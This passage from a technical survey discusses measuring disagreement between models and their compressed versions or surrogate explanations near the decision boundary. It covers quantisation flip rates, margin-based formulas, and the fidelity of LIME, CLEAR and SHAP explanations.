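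The tests covered BERT-small, a compact language model, on two text datasets, DBPedia-14 (14 classes) and AG News (four classes). They also covered two CIFAR-10 image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-34 and the transformer DeiT-small. The band was the 20% of inputs with the lowest margins, and *g* passed if its boundary disagreement plus the sampling correction was at most 10%.

On DBPedia-14, boundary disagreement was 5.21%, or 6.36% with the correction, so *g* passed. On AG News it was 21.25%, so *g* failed even without the correction. Both image classifiers failed at every level of pruning that removed whole neurons or channels, although Lee and colleagues give no disagreement rates for them.

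They conclude that the difference lies in the architecture, because image classifiers spread the information about a class over features that other classes also use. The evidence for this is weak, because BERT-small also failed on one of its two datasets, and the lowest-margin fifth of one dataset may contain much closer decisions than that of another. The two text collections differ in vocabulary and subject as well as in the number of classes, and Lee and colleagues say only a controlled study could explain the gap between them.

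On DBPedia, 5.21% of the texts in the band near the decision boundary changed label. The band holds 20% of all texts, so these changes affect about 1% of the total. The results don't include disagreement outside the band, so the overall rate could be higher.

### Faults that an average inside the band can hide

The 5.21% figure is for the combined model. Individual DBPedia components disagreed with *f* on 1.65% to 50.72% of low-margin inputs, with a median of 6.75%. A component's error often leaves the combined label unchanged, because the component for *f*'s chosen class may still have the highest score. But if the worst component were used alone, for example to detect texts of its class, it would disagree with *f* on about half of the low-margin inputs.

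An average could hide the combined model's own flips in the same way. Suppose the band contains equal numbers of texts from 14 classes, and *g* flips 50.7% of one class and 1.7% of each of the others. The average is then 5.2%, well below the limit. AG News had no such outlier, as each of its four components disagreed with *f* on 18% to 31% of inputs.

Low boundary disagreement also doesn't show how *g* works internally. On DBPedia-14, Lee and colleagues compared their learned masks with two existing pruning methods. Wanda ranks weights by their size and the activity that passes through them, and the other ranks neurons by how much information their activity gives about the label. The overlap between two components is the number of parts they share divided by the number of distinct parts they use between them.

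| Method | Parts removed | Boundary disagreement | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned masks, uniform start | Neurons | 5.2% | 36% |
| Learned masks, started from weight sizes | Neurons | 12.7% | 92% |
| Wanda | Single weights | 1.0% | 99% |
| Wanda | Neurons | 38.0% | 99% |
| Information about the label | Neurons | 34.9% | 87% |

Wanda had the lowest boundary disagreement when it removed single weights, but its components were nearly identical. Two components that each kept a random half of the neurons would overlap by about one third, so an overlap of 36% is close to chance. Someone who wants separate modules needs to measure overlap as well as boundary disagreement, but overlap doesn't matter if the goal is only a smaller model that gives *f*'s labels.

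### Conversions that keep accuracy but change decisions

Before a trained model runs on a phone or a server, engineers usually pass it through a converter, which often quantises it too. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, tested the documented settings of four converters on four image classifiers and a sentiment classifier. The INT8 settings store weights, and usually intermediate values, as 8-bit integers. Most of these settings need a sample of inputs, called the calibration set, to choose the range the integers cover.

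Rane compared each converted model's labels with the original model's on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. Rerunning the original model gave identical logits, and all 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision reproduced every label. The label flips under INT8 therefore came from quantisation, not from the converters' other changes.

Four of the 14 INT8 conversions of image classifiers kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original model's, allowing for sampling error, but all four flipped more than 2% of decisions.

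| Classifier | Converter | Accuracy change (points) | Flips (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | −0.15 | 4.07% (3.65–4.53) |
| ResNet-50 | ExecuTorch | −0.48 | 2.48% (2.16–2.84) |
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | −0.42 | 2.42% (2.10–2.78) |
| DeiT-tiny | LiteRT | −0.06 | 3.65% (3.28–4.07) |

The ONNX Runtime version of ResNet-50 corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, a net loss of 12 correct answers. It flipped about 320 labels in all, so roughly 104 flips replaced one wrong label with another. *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, which introduced the word "flips" for compressed language models, uses a narrower definition that excludes those 104. Under that definition, the flip rate is about 2.75%.

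In one typical case, the original ResNet-50 gave golden retriever a probability of 0.14 and cocker spaniel 0.12. The LiteRT version gave golden retriever 0.12 and cocker spaniel 0.16.

On DeiT-tiny, the model converted with LiteRT had a global agreement of 96.35%, but 84% of its flips (interval 80% to 88%) were among the tenth of images with the smallest probability margins. Disagreement was therefore about 31% within this band, which can be identified from *f* alone, and about 0.6% outside it.

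The converters also tended to flip the same images. About 79% of LiteRT's ResNet-50 flips were also ExecuTorch's, 31.8 times as many as expected if the two sets were independent. The two use similar low-level code, but even the least similar pair of converters shared 6.8 times as many flips as expected.

Changing the calibration set can affect a converted model's decisions as much as changing the converter. Rane built the LiteRT version of DeiT-tiny twice, calibrating each build on a separate sample of 256 images. The two builds disagreed with each other on 4.16% of decisions, while one of them disagreed with the original model on 3.65%. A small difference between two converters is therefore weak evidence that either is better if each was measured on only one build.

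### Where the margin stopped locating flips

The AUROC is a common measure of how well margins pick out flips. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flip has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen input that kept its label. It is 0.5 if margins are no help and 1 if every flip has a smaller margin than every input that kept its label. Before the main runs, Rane predicted an AUROC of at least 0.85 for every converter's main INT8 settings on the image classifiers.

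The prediction held for ResNet-50 (0.90 to 0.97) and DeiT-tiny (0.92 to 0.96). It failed for two networks designed for phones, MobileNetV3 (0.68 to 0.92) and EfficientNet (0.63 to 0.84). INT8 conversion had cut MobileNetV3's accuracy by between 2.6 and 55 points and EfficientNet's by between 9 and 84, depending on the converter.

TensorRT's version of EfficientNet flipped 98% of decisions, so most of the flips must have had large margins. The score errors were so large that almost no margin was safe under the margin lemma. An accuracy test would have caught these conversions, so the margin predicted flips best in the conversions that such a test would miss. Its predictions seem to worsen gradually as accuracy falls, since a TensorRT version of ResNet-50 that lost 1.86 points of accuracy still had an AUROC of at least 0.90.

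### A probe set of 200 close calls

Rane also tested a check for new conversions that takes little compute. The check uses the 200 images, from a pool of 2,000 training images, on which the original model has the smallest margins. It flags a converted model if any of its 200 labels differs from the original model's. Selecting the images requires only the original model, so the same set works for every later conversion.

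The 200 low-margin images detected all 40 builds that had flipped at least 0.5% of decisions in the main test (95% interval 91% to 100%). A set of 200 random images detected 95% of them (83% to 99%). The intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that low-margin images detect more builds. For the sentiment classifier, low-margin inputs detected all 6 builds and random inputs detected 4, but 6 builds are too few to tell whether the two kinds of input differ.

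Random images did so well because most of the 40 builds were easy to catch. If a build flips 2.42% of decisions, as LiteRT's ResNet-50 did, 200 random inputs will include at least one flip 99% of the time. At a flip rate of 0.5%, the chance falls to 63%. Low-margin inputs should help most when the flip rate is this low. LiteRT's ResNet-50 flipped its decision on 51 of the low-margin images and 10 of the random ones. If a build with a 0.5% flip rate showed the same fivefold increase, the low-margin set would include at least one flip 99% of the time.

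The low-margin set also ranked the builds more accurately than random inputs did. Across 75 builds of the image classifiers, flips in the low-margin set had a rank correlation of 0.988 with flips in the main test, compared with 0.958 for flips in random images. For text, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.838.

Neither set produced a false alarm on the exact 32-bit conversions, but that was almost guaranteed, because a conversion that flips none of 7,854 images is unlikely to flip any of 200 others. By the rule of three, finding no flips among 200 low-margin inputs is still consistent with a boundary disagreement rate as high as about 1.5%. The 25.5% flip rate among the probes for LiteRT's ResNet-50 covers only low-margin inputs, so it is not the share of all decisions that changed.

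### Counting flips from the density of margins

Felicio explains how many decisions a given amount of compression will flip. The study covers 802 compressed or perturbed versions of 19 language models, on five collections of text. The versions come from nine methods, including rounding weights, pruning, deleting layers and adding random noise. At each position, the original model and its altered version read the same preceding text.

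Let Δ be the change in the top token's lead over the runner-up, and let ρ(0) be the density of logit margins at zero, which is the share of positions per unit of margin just above a tie. Then

$$\Pr[\text{flip}] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta|$$

To see why, suppose compression reduces every margin by the same small amount *a*. Every position with a margin below *a* flips, and if margins are evenly spread near zero, these positions are a share ρ(0)*a* of the total. If the changes vary in size, their average size replaces *a*. The factor of one half appears because compression increases about as many margins as it reduces, and an increase can't cause a flip.

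For example, if 2% of positions have a margin below 0.1, the density is 0.2 per logit. A mean change of 0.3 logits then flips about 0.2 × 0.3 / 2, or 3%, of decisions.

The formula assumes that the changes are small compared with the spread of margins, unrelated to the margin and equally likely in both directions. The last assumption held closely, as a median of 50.4% of changes at low-margin positions were downward. The formula also leaves out flips in which a third token overtakes the top two, but swaps between the top two made up a median of 87% of flips. For each collection of text, the median ratio of observed to predicted flips was between 0.93 and 1.09.

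Most flips change the prediction to the runner-up, so compression often makes a model's existing mistakes more frequent. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports this for language models that call software tools. When quantisation made these models fail more often, only 0.18% of the failures were of a kind that the full-precision model had not shown.

### What the formula implies for the band

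The formula also shows what a fixed cutoff κ achieves. Suppose κ is larger than nearly all the changes in the lead and margins are evenly spread up to κ. The band then holds a share ρ(0)κ of the inputs and nearly all the flips, so

$$d_{\text{in}} \approx \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta|}{\rho(0)\,\kappa} = \frac{\mathbb{E}|\Delta|}{2\kappa}$$

At a fixed κ, boundary disagreement depends mainly on how far the scores move, because the density of close calls cancels out. Global disagreement depends on both. In the example, with κ = 1, the band holds 20% of positions and boundary disagreement is 15%. On an easier text with half as many close calls, the same compression flips only 1.5% of decisions and the band holds 10% of positions, but boundary disagreement is still 15%.

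A band defined as a fixed share of inputs doesn't have this advantage. If the band always holds the lowest 20%, boundary disagreement on the easier text falls from 15% to 7.5%, even though the compression is the same. This could explain part of the difference between DBPedia-14 and AG News, since Lee and colleagues used the lowest 20% for both.

As κ shrinks towards zero, the formula no longer applies and the flip rate approaches one half. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) shows this in LLaDA and Dream, two language models that fill in many positions in a text at once. With 4-bit weights and activations, 47% of LLaDA's decisions and 51% of Dream's flipped where the margin was below 0.1. Agreement measured only within that band would have been no better than choosing at random between the top two tokens. Across all decisions, margins still predicted flips well, with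 AUROCs of 0.987 for LLaDA and 0.939 for Dream.

Measuring very small margins also requires precise arithmetic. Felicio found that language models running in a common 16-bit format can only produce logits in steps of 0.0625 to 0.25, so a median of 1.16% of positions had an exact tie. A margin cutoff smaller than one step selects only these ties. Computing the final logits in 32 bits avoids this.

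*Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) considers how far quantisation moves the boundary. If quantisation changes the lead by at most a small amount, the boundary moves by at most roughly that amount divided by the slope of the lead. A change of 0.3 can move the boundary by 0.1 where the slope is 3, but by 3 where the slope is 0.1. A distance band wide enough for the steep parts of the boundary may therefore miss flips near the flat parts. A margin band catches flips near both because it is based on the lead itself.

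### From total variation to flips

Published reports on compressed models often give a distance between probabilities instead of a flip rate. Felicio found that one such distance, the average total variation, approximately equals the flip rate. The ratio of flip rate to average total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the 802 versions.

The simplest case has two competing tokens. If the top token leads by *g* logits, its probability is σ(*g*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*g*</sup>), and a small change Δ in the lead moves about σ(*g*)σ(−*g*)|Δ| of probability. Averaging over evenly spread margins gives

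$$\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta|\int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\,dg = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta|$$

which is the formula for flips, so the ratio is one. Real models depart from this case in two ways. Margins become rarer away from zero, which raises the ratio, and other tokens also gain or lose probability, which lowers it. The two effects mostly cancel.

Felicio registered predictions before testing new data. On a new collection of Python code, the ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models. Felicio also tested 38 versions of three models from outside the original study. These versions ran on real low-precision software or came from public releases, and 37 of them stayed in the earlier range. But on code, the typical ratio for Mistral-Nemo, one of the new models, fell to 0.91, below the registered limit. Felicio recommends counting flips directly whenever both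 models are available, since it takes no more work than measuring total variation.

Similar flip rates can accompany very different changes in accuracy. On grade-school mathematics problems, two pruning methods produced nearly the same flip rate in the language model Gemma-3-4B, but one lowered its accuracy by 33.3 points and the other, Wanda, raised it by 4.8.

### The same compression on harder questions

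The share of close calls varies widely between datasets. Khan and Tiwari counted the items on which Laya's margin was below one logit, meaning its top answer was less than 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up. These made up 4% of the 1,221 synthetic items resembling Laya's training data and 59% of the 800 questions from public benchmarks. The median margins were 5.7 and 0.7 logits, respectively. Every compression method flipped more decisions on the benchmark questions than on the synthetic items.

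| Compression of Laya | Flips on items like its training data | Flips on benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| 6-bit weights | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| 4-bit weights | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Eight layers deleted | 2.5% | 24.2% |

Margins below one were about 15 times as common on the benchmark questions as on the items resembling the model's training data, but 4-bit rounding flipped only five times as many decisions. One reason is that it also flipped items with larger margins. It changed 53 decisions on the items resembling the training data, roughly the number of items there with a margin below one. Unless nearly all of those flipped, many of the flipped items had larger margins. In a straight-line fit of the new margins to the old ones, the typical scatter at 4 bits was 1.3 logits, so a band with κ = 1 was too narrow for this compression.

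After layer deletion, the relation between total variation and flips no longer held. On the items like Laya's training data, weight rounding caused 0.92 flips per unit of total variation, but layer deletion caused only 0.07. With eight layers deleted, each extra logit of margin in the original model added only about 0.11 logits to the margin in the pruned model, so the probabilities moved a great deal while most labels stayed the same. Felicio's formula failed because it assumes that the changes are unrelated to the margin, whereas large margins shrank the most. Khan and Tiwari's fit allows for shrinkage but treats the remaining scatter as equal at every margin. It also failed, predicting that 11.6% of labels would flip when only 2.4% did.

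The original model's margins helped to locate flips under every method, but less well when compression flipped more decisions. The AUROC was 0.99 with 8-bit weights, 0.91 with 4-bit weights and 0.78 with 3-bit weights, which flipped 15.3% of decisions. It was lowest, at 0.72, after Khan and Tiwari removed a quarter of the network's attention heads, which flipped 27.4%. A tester needs a larger sample from outside the band for a heavily compressed model, because more of the flips are there.

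## Judging explanations by agreement near the boundary

People read a surrogate's rules or weights to learn why *f* gave a label and what would have changed it. Agreement between the surrogate and *f* is evidence that they can rely on this explanation, and the strength of that evidence depends on where the test inputs are.

### Three places to measure agreement

Suppose *f* approves a loan if income is above 40 and debt is below 20, both in thousands of dollars. An approved applicant with an income of 43 and a debt of 5 wants an explanation. The closest point on the boundary has an income of 40 and the same debt. One surrogate approves everyone, and another approves anyone with an income above 40. The table gives each surrogate's agreement with *f*, assuming inputs are evenly spread and half of the boundary band lies along each threshold.

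| Test inputs | Approve everyone | Approve if income is above 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 of the applicant | 100% | 100% |
| Within 2 of the closest boundary point | 50% | 100% |
| Within 2 of the boundary anywhere | about 50% | about 75% |

The surrogate that approves everyone agrees perfectly with *f* around the applicant, but it explains nothing. Around the boundary point closest to the applicant, only the income rule still agrees well with *f*, and it correctly identifies which change would have led to a refusal. The income rule scores lower along the whole boundary because it ignores debt. That penalty is fair if the rule is meant to describe *f* for all applicants, but not if it is meant to explain one decision. Boundary disagreement, as defined earlier, covers the whole boundary, so it suits global surrogates, while a local surrogate needs to be tested around the closest boundary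 point.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should describe only the boundary. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, argue that it should. Someone refused a mortgage may not care that a better credit score would have lowered their estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but they probably do care what would have changed the bank's decision. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, want an explanation to also cover the classifier's score and how much each feature contributed to it. On their view, the test region has to stretch from the explained input to just past the boundary.

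### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

The best-known local surrogate method is LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. For tabular data it works as follows:

1. Draw random inputs with the same mean and spread as the data.
2. Record *f*'s probability for each one.
3. Give more weight to inputs closer to the one being explained.
4. Fit a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and present the coefficients as the explanation.

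The weights in step 3 fall slowly with distance from the explained input. Their default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With 16 features, the width is 3, and an input three standard deviations away still counts 61% as much as the explained input.

In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest on points arranged in two interlocking half-moons and used LIME to explain its labels at three scattered points. The three lines LIME fitted had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point. The lines followed the overall shape of the boundary instead of the part near each point.

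To measure the problem, Laugel and colleagues defined the local fidelity of a surrogate $g_x$ fitted to explain input *x*:

$$\text{LocalFid}(x, g_x) = \operatorname{Acc}_{x_i \in V_x}\left(f(x_i),\, g_x(x_i)\right)$$

$V_x$ is a ball around *x*, and they draw the test inputs uniformly from it. Acc can be any measure of accuracy. They use the AUROC, which here is the probability that $g_x$ gives a higher score to a random input from one of *f*'s two classes than to a random input from the other.

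To look for the closest label change, their own method first samples inputs in a growing ball around *x* until *f* gives one of them a different label. It then draws inputs from a ball around that point and fits a linear surrogate to *f*'s labels for them. They compared it with LIME on random forests trained on four public datasets, using test balls with a radius of 5% of the distance from *x* to the farthest data point.

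| Dataset | LIME | LIME with narrower weights | Sampling centred on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Moving the centre of the sample improved agreement a lot, while narrowing LIME's weights barely helped, even with the best width for each dataset. The test balls were centred on the explained inputs, as LIME's weights are, so the new method's advantage did not come from being tested on its own training region.

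The AUROC depends only on the order of the surrogate's scores, so it doesn't detect when a surrogate has the right slope but puts the label change in the wrong place, which an applicant would want to know. In the earlier one-variable example, where *f* switches at 0 and *g* at 0.1, a *g* whose score rises steadily has an AUROC of 1 even though it disagrees with *f* between 0 and 0.1. The AUROC is also undefined if *f* gives every input in the ball the same label, which can happen because, as Laugel and colleagues warn, a small ball may not reach the boundary.

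Dense sampling in a ball also becomes impractical as features are added, because the number of inputs needed to fill the ball grows exponentially. Vlassopoulos and colleagues instead sample along the feature directions. They find the boundary point by bisecting between the explained input and nearby training examples with the other label, which keeps the search close to real data.

### Training at the boundary, testing around the input

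*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) fits the surrogate to pairs of points, one on each side of the boundary. It adds a little random noise to the explained input to get 150 neighbours. From each neighbour, it searches for a small change that alters *f*'s label, then for a small change to the altered point that restores the label. The two points these changes produce form a pair, and a logistic regression fitted to all 300 points is the explanation.

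The experiments covered six datasets, with three kinds of neural network for each. The score, *R*², is one minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to the variance of *f*'s probabilities, so a surrogate that always predicts the average probability scores zero. The best version of the method averaged 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME, and some version of it had the highest score in 16 of the 18 cases. Its explanations were also a little more stable. When the input being explained was changed slightly, the overlap between the old and new lists of the top five features averaged 0.90 to 0.93, depending on the version, compared with 0.88 for LIME.

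The gap in *R*² is hard to interpret because Khadka and colleagues tested each method on its own neighbourhood. LIME's samples spread across the whole dataset, where a linear fit is much harder than in a small ball. Testing both methods on the same inputs would show how much of the gain comes from the paired points and how much from the easier test. Both neighbourhoods also surround the input being explained, so *R*² does not measure how often the surrogate gives the wrong label near the boundary.

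*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) keeps the sample around the explained input but changes the shape of the surrogate. Its method, HF-LIME, fits a function made of straight pieces that can bend at chosen feature values. Across five datasets, three kinds of classifier and six neighbourhood widths, its typical error in *f*'s probability was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON, an earlier method, draws the same kind of local sample but fits a linear model, so the comparison with it isolates the benefit of letting the surrogate bend.

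A surrogate can have a low error in such a neighbourhood without capturing a label change. On breast-cancer data with a simple probabilistic classifier, both HF-LIME and LEMON had an error of 0.001 at LIME's default width. An error that small across such a wide neighbourhood suggests that *f*'s probability hardly varied there. If so, a constant surrogate, like the one that approves everyone, would have done about as well.

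### Measuring how far the label change is misplaced

White and d'Avila Garcez replace the flip rate with a distance. Their method, CLEAR, changes one feature of the explained input at a time, in regular steps, until *f*'s label changes. It then solves the surrogate's equation for the change in that feature at which the surrogate would switch. The error is the gap between the two:

$$\text{error} = \left|\text{change needed according to } g - \text{change needed according to } f\right|$$

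In one example, a network gave a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. The patient's glucose value was 0.537 on the study's rescaled measure. The network's label changed once glucose fell by 0.557, while the surrogate predicted the change after a fall of 0.512, an error of 0.045.

Comparing how far an input must move to change each model's label requires no band width and recovers information that a narrow band loses. Once the band is narrower than the shift in the one-variable example, the shifted model and a constant model both disagree with *f* half the time. Starting from an explained input at −3, the input must increase by 3 to change *f*'s label and by 3.1 to change the shifted model's label, so the error is 0.1. The constant model fails outright because its label never changes.

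Surrogates can match almost all of a network's labels and still place label changes far from the network's. In one run on census data (the Adult dataset), the surrogates gave the right label 98% of the time, but only 59% of their label changes were within 0.25 of the network's. On credit data, LIME's surrogates labelled over 94% of test cases correctly but placed only 12% of label changes within 0.25. CLEAR did better than LIME on all five datasets. It fits its surrogates to a sample balanced between the classes, and can add the label changes it has already found as extra training points.

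| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR, also fitted to the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

The last column overstates the improvement because its surrogates were trained on the same label changes they have to locate in the test. The middle column is the fairer comparison with LIME.

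The measure changes one feature at a time, so it misses cases where *f*'s label changes only if income and debt both change. It scores only the label changes that *f* has, so a surrogate isn't penalized if it has an extra one along another feature. The effect of the 0.25 threshold also depends on how each feature is scaled.

### Explaining close calls

If the explained input is on the boundary, the region around it is also the region around its closest boundary point. Burger studied this case with 50 inputs to which a network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. The surrogates' mean squared error was about twice as high close to these inputs as over the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3% of the test inputs were in the close region, and 78.3% were in the outermost region, where the surrogates fitted best.

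At the explained inputs, the surrogates' probabilities differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. If the network gives a probability of 0.5, a typical surrogate would report roughly 0.31 or 0.69. White and d'Avila Garcez found larger errors in a worked example from a LIME tutorial, where the surrogate's probability at the explained input differed from the classifier's by more than 0.4 in about 20% of cases.

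Surrogates for image classifiers show a similar gap between average agreement and agreement on close calls. The surrogates that Tredowicz and colleagues built reached about 99% balanced fidelity but agreed with the classifier much less often on the 18 images it rejected most narrowly. On images it accepted by less than 3 logits, agreement was 89% to 99%, though this too is based on few images (29 in the beagle test and 8 in the school-bus test). The surrogates therefore seem to err mostly by accepting images that the classifier narrowly rejects, which would happen if their boundary lay slightly too far out.

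Tredowicz and colleagues then turned each surrogate into a scorecard for people to read. Certain kinds of image region, such as a dog's ears, earn points if they cover enough of the image, and the image counts as a beagle if the points reach a set total. For beagles, this simplification lowered balanced fidelity only from 99.2% to 98.6%. But on photographs from the five classes most similar to beagles, all of them dogs, the explanation reproduced only 15.7% of the classifier's rejections, down from 33.5%. A reader who compared the two versions only on average fidelity would miss this drop.

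People who use the explanation can repeat such errors. Thirty participants studied scorecards with six solved examples each and then predicted the classifier's answers for 24 new photographs. They were right 60.4% of the time overall but only 30% of the time on photographs where the scorecard disagreed with the classifier, because they followed the scorecard.

### What agreement guarantees

Close agreement supports one kind of statement about *f*. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) study inputs with yes-or-no features. Each of their explanations is a weighted sum of at most *k* features and matches *f*'s output exactly at *x*, the input being explained. To generate test inputs, they flip each feature of *x* independently with probability $1/(1+e^{\sigma})$, so a larger σ keeps the inputs closer to *x*.

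They compare two errors. The fidelity error is the average squared difference between the explanation's score and *f*'s output, scaled so that a completely wrong label counts as 1. The relevance error is the probability that *f* gives a different label from *x*'s to an input that has the same explanation score as *x*. An explanation with a low relevance error lets its reader say that *f* treats nearly all such inputs alike. Koriche and colleagues prove that

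$$\text{relevance error} \le (1+e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}$$

The proof resembles the earlier argument about dilution. Among inputs with the same explanation score as *x*, every change in *f*'s label is an error of the explanation. These inputs include all those that match *x* on the *k* features. Each feature keeps its value with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$, so the inputs with the same score make up at least $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$ of the total. The error rate within a group is at most the overall error rate divided by the group's share of the total.

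With five features and σ = 3, the factor is about 1.27, so a fidelity error of 2% limits the relevance error to about 2.6%. With σ = 0, every combination of features is equally likely and the factor is 32, which raises the limit to 64%. Agreement is therefore most informative when the test inputs stay close to *x*.

### The right label from the wrong feature

The guarantee concerns the labels *f* gives, but people often read an explanation as showing which features *f* uses. Suppose an applicant's stated income equals their verified income in every one of a bank's records. The classifier *f* approves applicants whose stated income is above 40, and a surrogate *g* approves those whose verified income is above 40. They agree on every record, so boundary disagreement is zero at every band width, and so is *r*, the off-boundary disagreement, even though *g* uses the wrong feature. This error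 would matter to a bank that wants to know whether applicants could get a loan by overstating their income.

A larger sample of the same records can't help, because none of them distinguishes the two rules. Measuring near the boundary does help if the two incomes are only nearly equal. Suppose stated income, measured from the threshold, is spread evenly between −5 and 5, and verified income is 0.1 higher or lower at random. The rules can disagree only when stated income is within 0.1 of the threshold, and they disagree on half of those records. They therefore agree on 99% of all records, but on only 90% of those within 0.5 of the threshold and 50% of those within 0.1.

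These rates are identical to those for the shifted threshold, so the rate alone can't be used to tell which fault *g* has. The direction of the flips helps distinguish them, because a shifted threshold produces flips on only one side of *f*'s boundary, while the wrong income produces them equally on both sides.

Burger found that explanations can change while agreement stays almost the same. For 250 census records, he fitted linear surrogates to a random forest using several samples of nearby records. Shuffling feature values among the sampled records changed the most important feature in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when he only redrew the sample. The mean squared error on real neighbouring records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so fidelity gave no basis for choosing among surrogates that differed on the most important feature.

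### Inputs that separate the features

To find out which income *f* uses, one can change stated income and leave verified income alone. If *f*'s label changes and *g*'s does not, *g* uses the wrong feature. CLEAR makes such a change whenever it moves one feature and holds the rest fixed. The random flips that Koriche and colleagues use also separate the two features. Bisecting between real records does not separate them, because if the two incomes are equal in both records, they are equal everywhere on the line between them.

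An input that separates the features may be impossible. About 73% of the census records that Burger perturbed with random noise broke physical constraints, mostly because capital gains or losses became negative. Both values are zero in many records. In those records, symmetric noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better.

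How often sampled inputs break physical constraints depends heavily on the features. With a different set of features from the same dataset, without capital gains and losses, LIME's own sampler broke them only 0.2% of the time. But a check for unusual combinations flagged 35.9% of its inputs, compared with 10.1% of real records. Resampling whole records from the neighbourhood broke no constraints, but it can't separate two features that always match in the records.

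A disagreement on separated inputs counts against *g* only if such inputs could arise. An applicant could state an income that differs from the verified one, so the bank should care which of them *f* uses. If the two features were one thermometer's reading in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, only a recording error would separate them. *f* would also have had no training examples of such a case, so its label there could be arbitrary.

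The road beneath the bus, which appears in many photographs of buses, is one of the six kinds of region on a school-bus scorecard. To test whether the regions that count towards a class matter to the classifier, Tredowicz and colleagues replaced them with pixels from another image. The classifier changed its decision after 8.1% of these edits in the beagle test and 6.5% in the school-bus test. The surrogates matched only 2.4% and 3.8% of those changes, although they agreed with the classifier on 99% of ordinary photographs. Because the edited images look unnatural, these results are weak evidence about real photographs, but they are strong evidence against using the surrogates to predict the effect of an edit.

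Testing an explanation method on data with a known classification rule avoids the problem. Vlassopoulos and colleagues generated images of flowers from five parameters, such as petal length, and assigned the classes with a rule based on four of them. Their method accurately recovered the rule's weights from a trained network's labels. However, they drew the five parameters independently, so the data contained inputs that help separate the parameters' effects. Real data may lack such inputs.

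### Comparing attributions directly

Another way to test a surrogate is to compare which features *f* and *g* credit for the same output. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, divides the difference between a model's output at *x* and its average output among the features. It reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages the results over all possible orders. With $\phi_f(x)$ and $\phi_g(x)$ for the two lists of SHAP values, the average gap over *n* inputs is

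$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert \phi_f(x_i) - \phi_g(x_i)\right\rVert$$

To focus on close calls, one can average only over inputs in the band.

The result for the two incomes depends on how SHAP fills in withheld features. Suppose each model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and both approve 60% of applicants. For an approved applicant, SHAP divides the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 0.6 among the features. If it draws the withheld income from other records, regardless of the known income, it assigns the whole 0.4 to stated income for *f* and to verified income for *g*. The gap between the two explanations is $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2}$, or about 0.57, which shows that *g* relies on the wrong feature.

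If SHAP instead draws the missing income from records that match the known income, either income determines the other. Each income then receives an attribution of 0.2 in both models, so the gap is zero. The first version detects the fault only because it runs the models on applicants whose two incomes differ, and such applicants may be impossible.

A large gap can also come from a difference in units. SHAP values for a logistic regression are often in logits, while those for a forest are usually in probabilities, so the lists may differ greatly even if both models rely on the same features to the same degree. Comparing only the directions of the two lists removes a difference in overall scale, but it also ignores real differences in how strongly the models respond. Exact SHAP values usually take too much computation for large models, and the error in the approximations also adds to the gap.

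## When disagreement near the boundary matters

A flip near the boundary may matter very little, because *f* scores the two classes almost equally there. If so, a test confined to the band measures the disagreements that matter least. The strength of this objection depends on what people use *g* for.

### The expected cost of a flip

Suppose a calibrated *f* with two classes gives its chosen label a probability of *p*. Flipping that decision adds an expected 2*p* − 1 errors, which is the probability margin, as the discussion of cancellation showed. The margin is 0.04 at *p* = 0.52 and 0.90 at *p* = 0.95, so flipping one decision at 0.95 adds about as many expected errors as flipping 22 decisions at 0.52.

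Ranking two compressed copies by their disagreement near the boundary can put the worse one first. If one copy flips 2% of all decisions, all where the classifier's confidence is 0.52, it adds 0.08 percentage points of error. If another flips only 0.2%, all at a confidence of 0.95, it adds 0.18 points. The second copy adds more error, but only the first would fail a test on low-margin inputs.

Closer agreement also limits how much a model can be simplified. Yajima and Matsui tried two rules for deciding how far to prune tree ensembles, both with a fidelity target of 95%. Over 12 datasets, the rule that pruned more removed 70.8% of the ensemble on average and kept 98.77% fidelity, while the other removed 57.2% and kept 99.72%. If the extra disagreements were all near the decision boundary, many engineers would choose the smaller ensemble.

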